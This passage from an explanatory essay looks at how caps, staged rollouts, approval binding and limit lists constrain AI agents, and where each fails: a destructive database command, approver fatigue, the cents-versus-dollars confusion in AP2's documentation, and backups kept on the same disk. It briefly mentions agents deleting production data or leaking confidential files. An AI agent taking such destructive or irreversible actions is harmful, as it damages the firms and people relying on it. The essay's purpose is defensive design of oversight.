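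The cap is also much weaker if a single item can be very valuable, because w has to be large enough to cover the worst case. A cap of one volume per step wouldn't have saved PocketOS's production database. A payment tool can cap the amount of money instead of the number of transfers, but to cap the value of files, someone first has to decide what each one is worth.

A loose limit may not stop a mistake. Prisma 8 can reject any `DELETE` command without a `WHERE` clause, but the booking command with `id > 4` has one and would still delete 9,996 bookings. Madden's example settings also limit each query to 10,000 rows, but even if that limit counts deleted rows, it would be too high to stop this command.

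#### Acting in stages

In a staged rollout, an agent makes a change for a few people first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. An agent that has to email 10,000 customers could write to 100 of them, wait a day for complaints, and then send the rest. Suppose the email shows the wrong price to 2 percent of customers. If the agent picks the first 100 at random, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of them sees the error. The firm still depends on that customer to complain and on someone to read the complaint in time.

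Stages are much less useful for protecting secrets. If the email includes a confidential document, the first 100 recipients are enough to make it public.

The backup tool could combine several of these limits by copying files in small batches, stopping when the new disk is nearly full, and keeping all existing backups for at least a week. If the executor picks the wrong folder, someone can delete the new copies the next day. But if everyone in the company can read that folder, the first batch might include the payroll file, and deleting that copy the next day doesn't undo the disclosure.

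### What the guarantees cost

Exact binding creates extra work for the approver. If each step of a ten-step plan has a 5 percent chance of needing a change, about 40 percent of runs will need at least one new approval, and an approver responsible for 50 runs a day will get about 25 requests. She may start approving them without reading them closely. The executor would still do exactly what she approved, but her approval would no longer be good evidence that the action is acceptable.

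A list or a limit reduces the number of requests, but an error in it applies to every action it covers. Such an error could easily arise from AP2's documentation, which defines payment limits as whole numbers of cents but gives a maximum of 100.50 in one example, which looks like dollars. Another example uses 20000 for a limit of $200. A program that read this number as dollars would allow payments up to 100 times the limit the user intended, and the user's signature on the mandate would still be valid.

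Any of these guarantees can also fail because of something nobody thought to include. Suppose `/mnt/backup2` is on the same physical disk as `/srv/data`. An approver who doesn't know this could approve the new folder by name or put it on her list. The new folder could have stricter permissions than the old one, and the executor could copy the files slowly and without overwriting anything. If that disk fails, the company still loses both the original files and the new backup.
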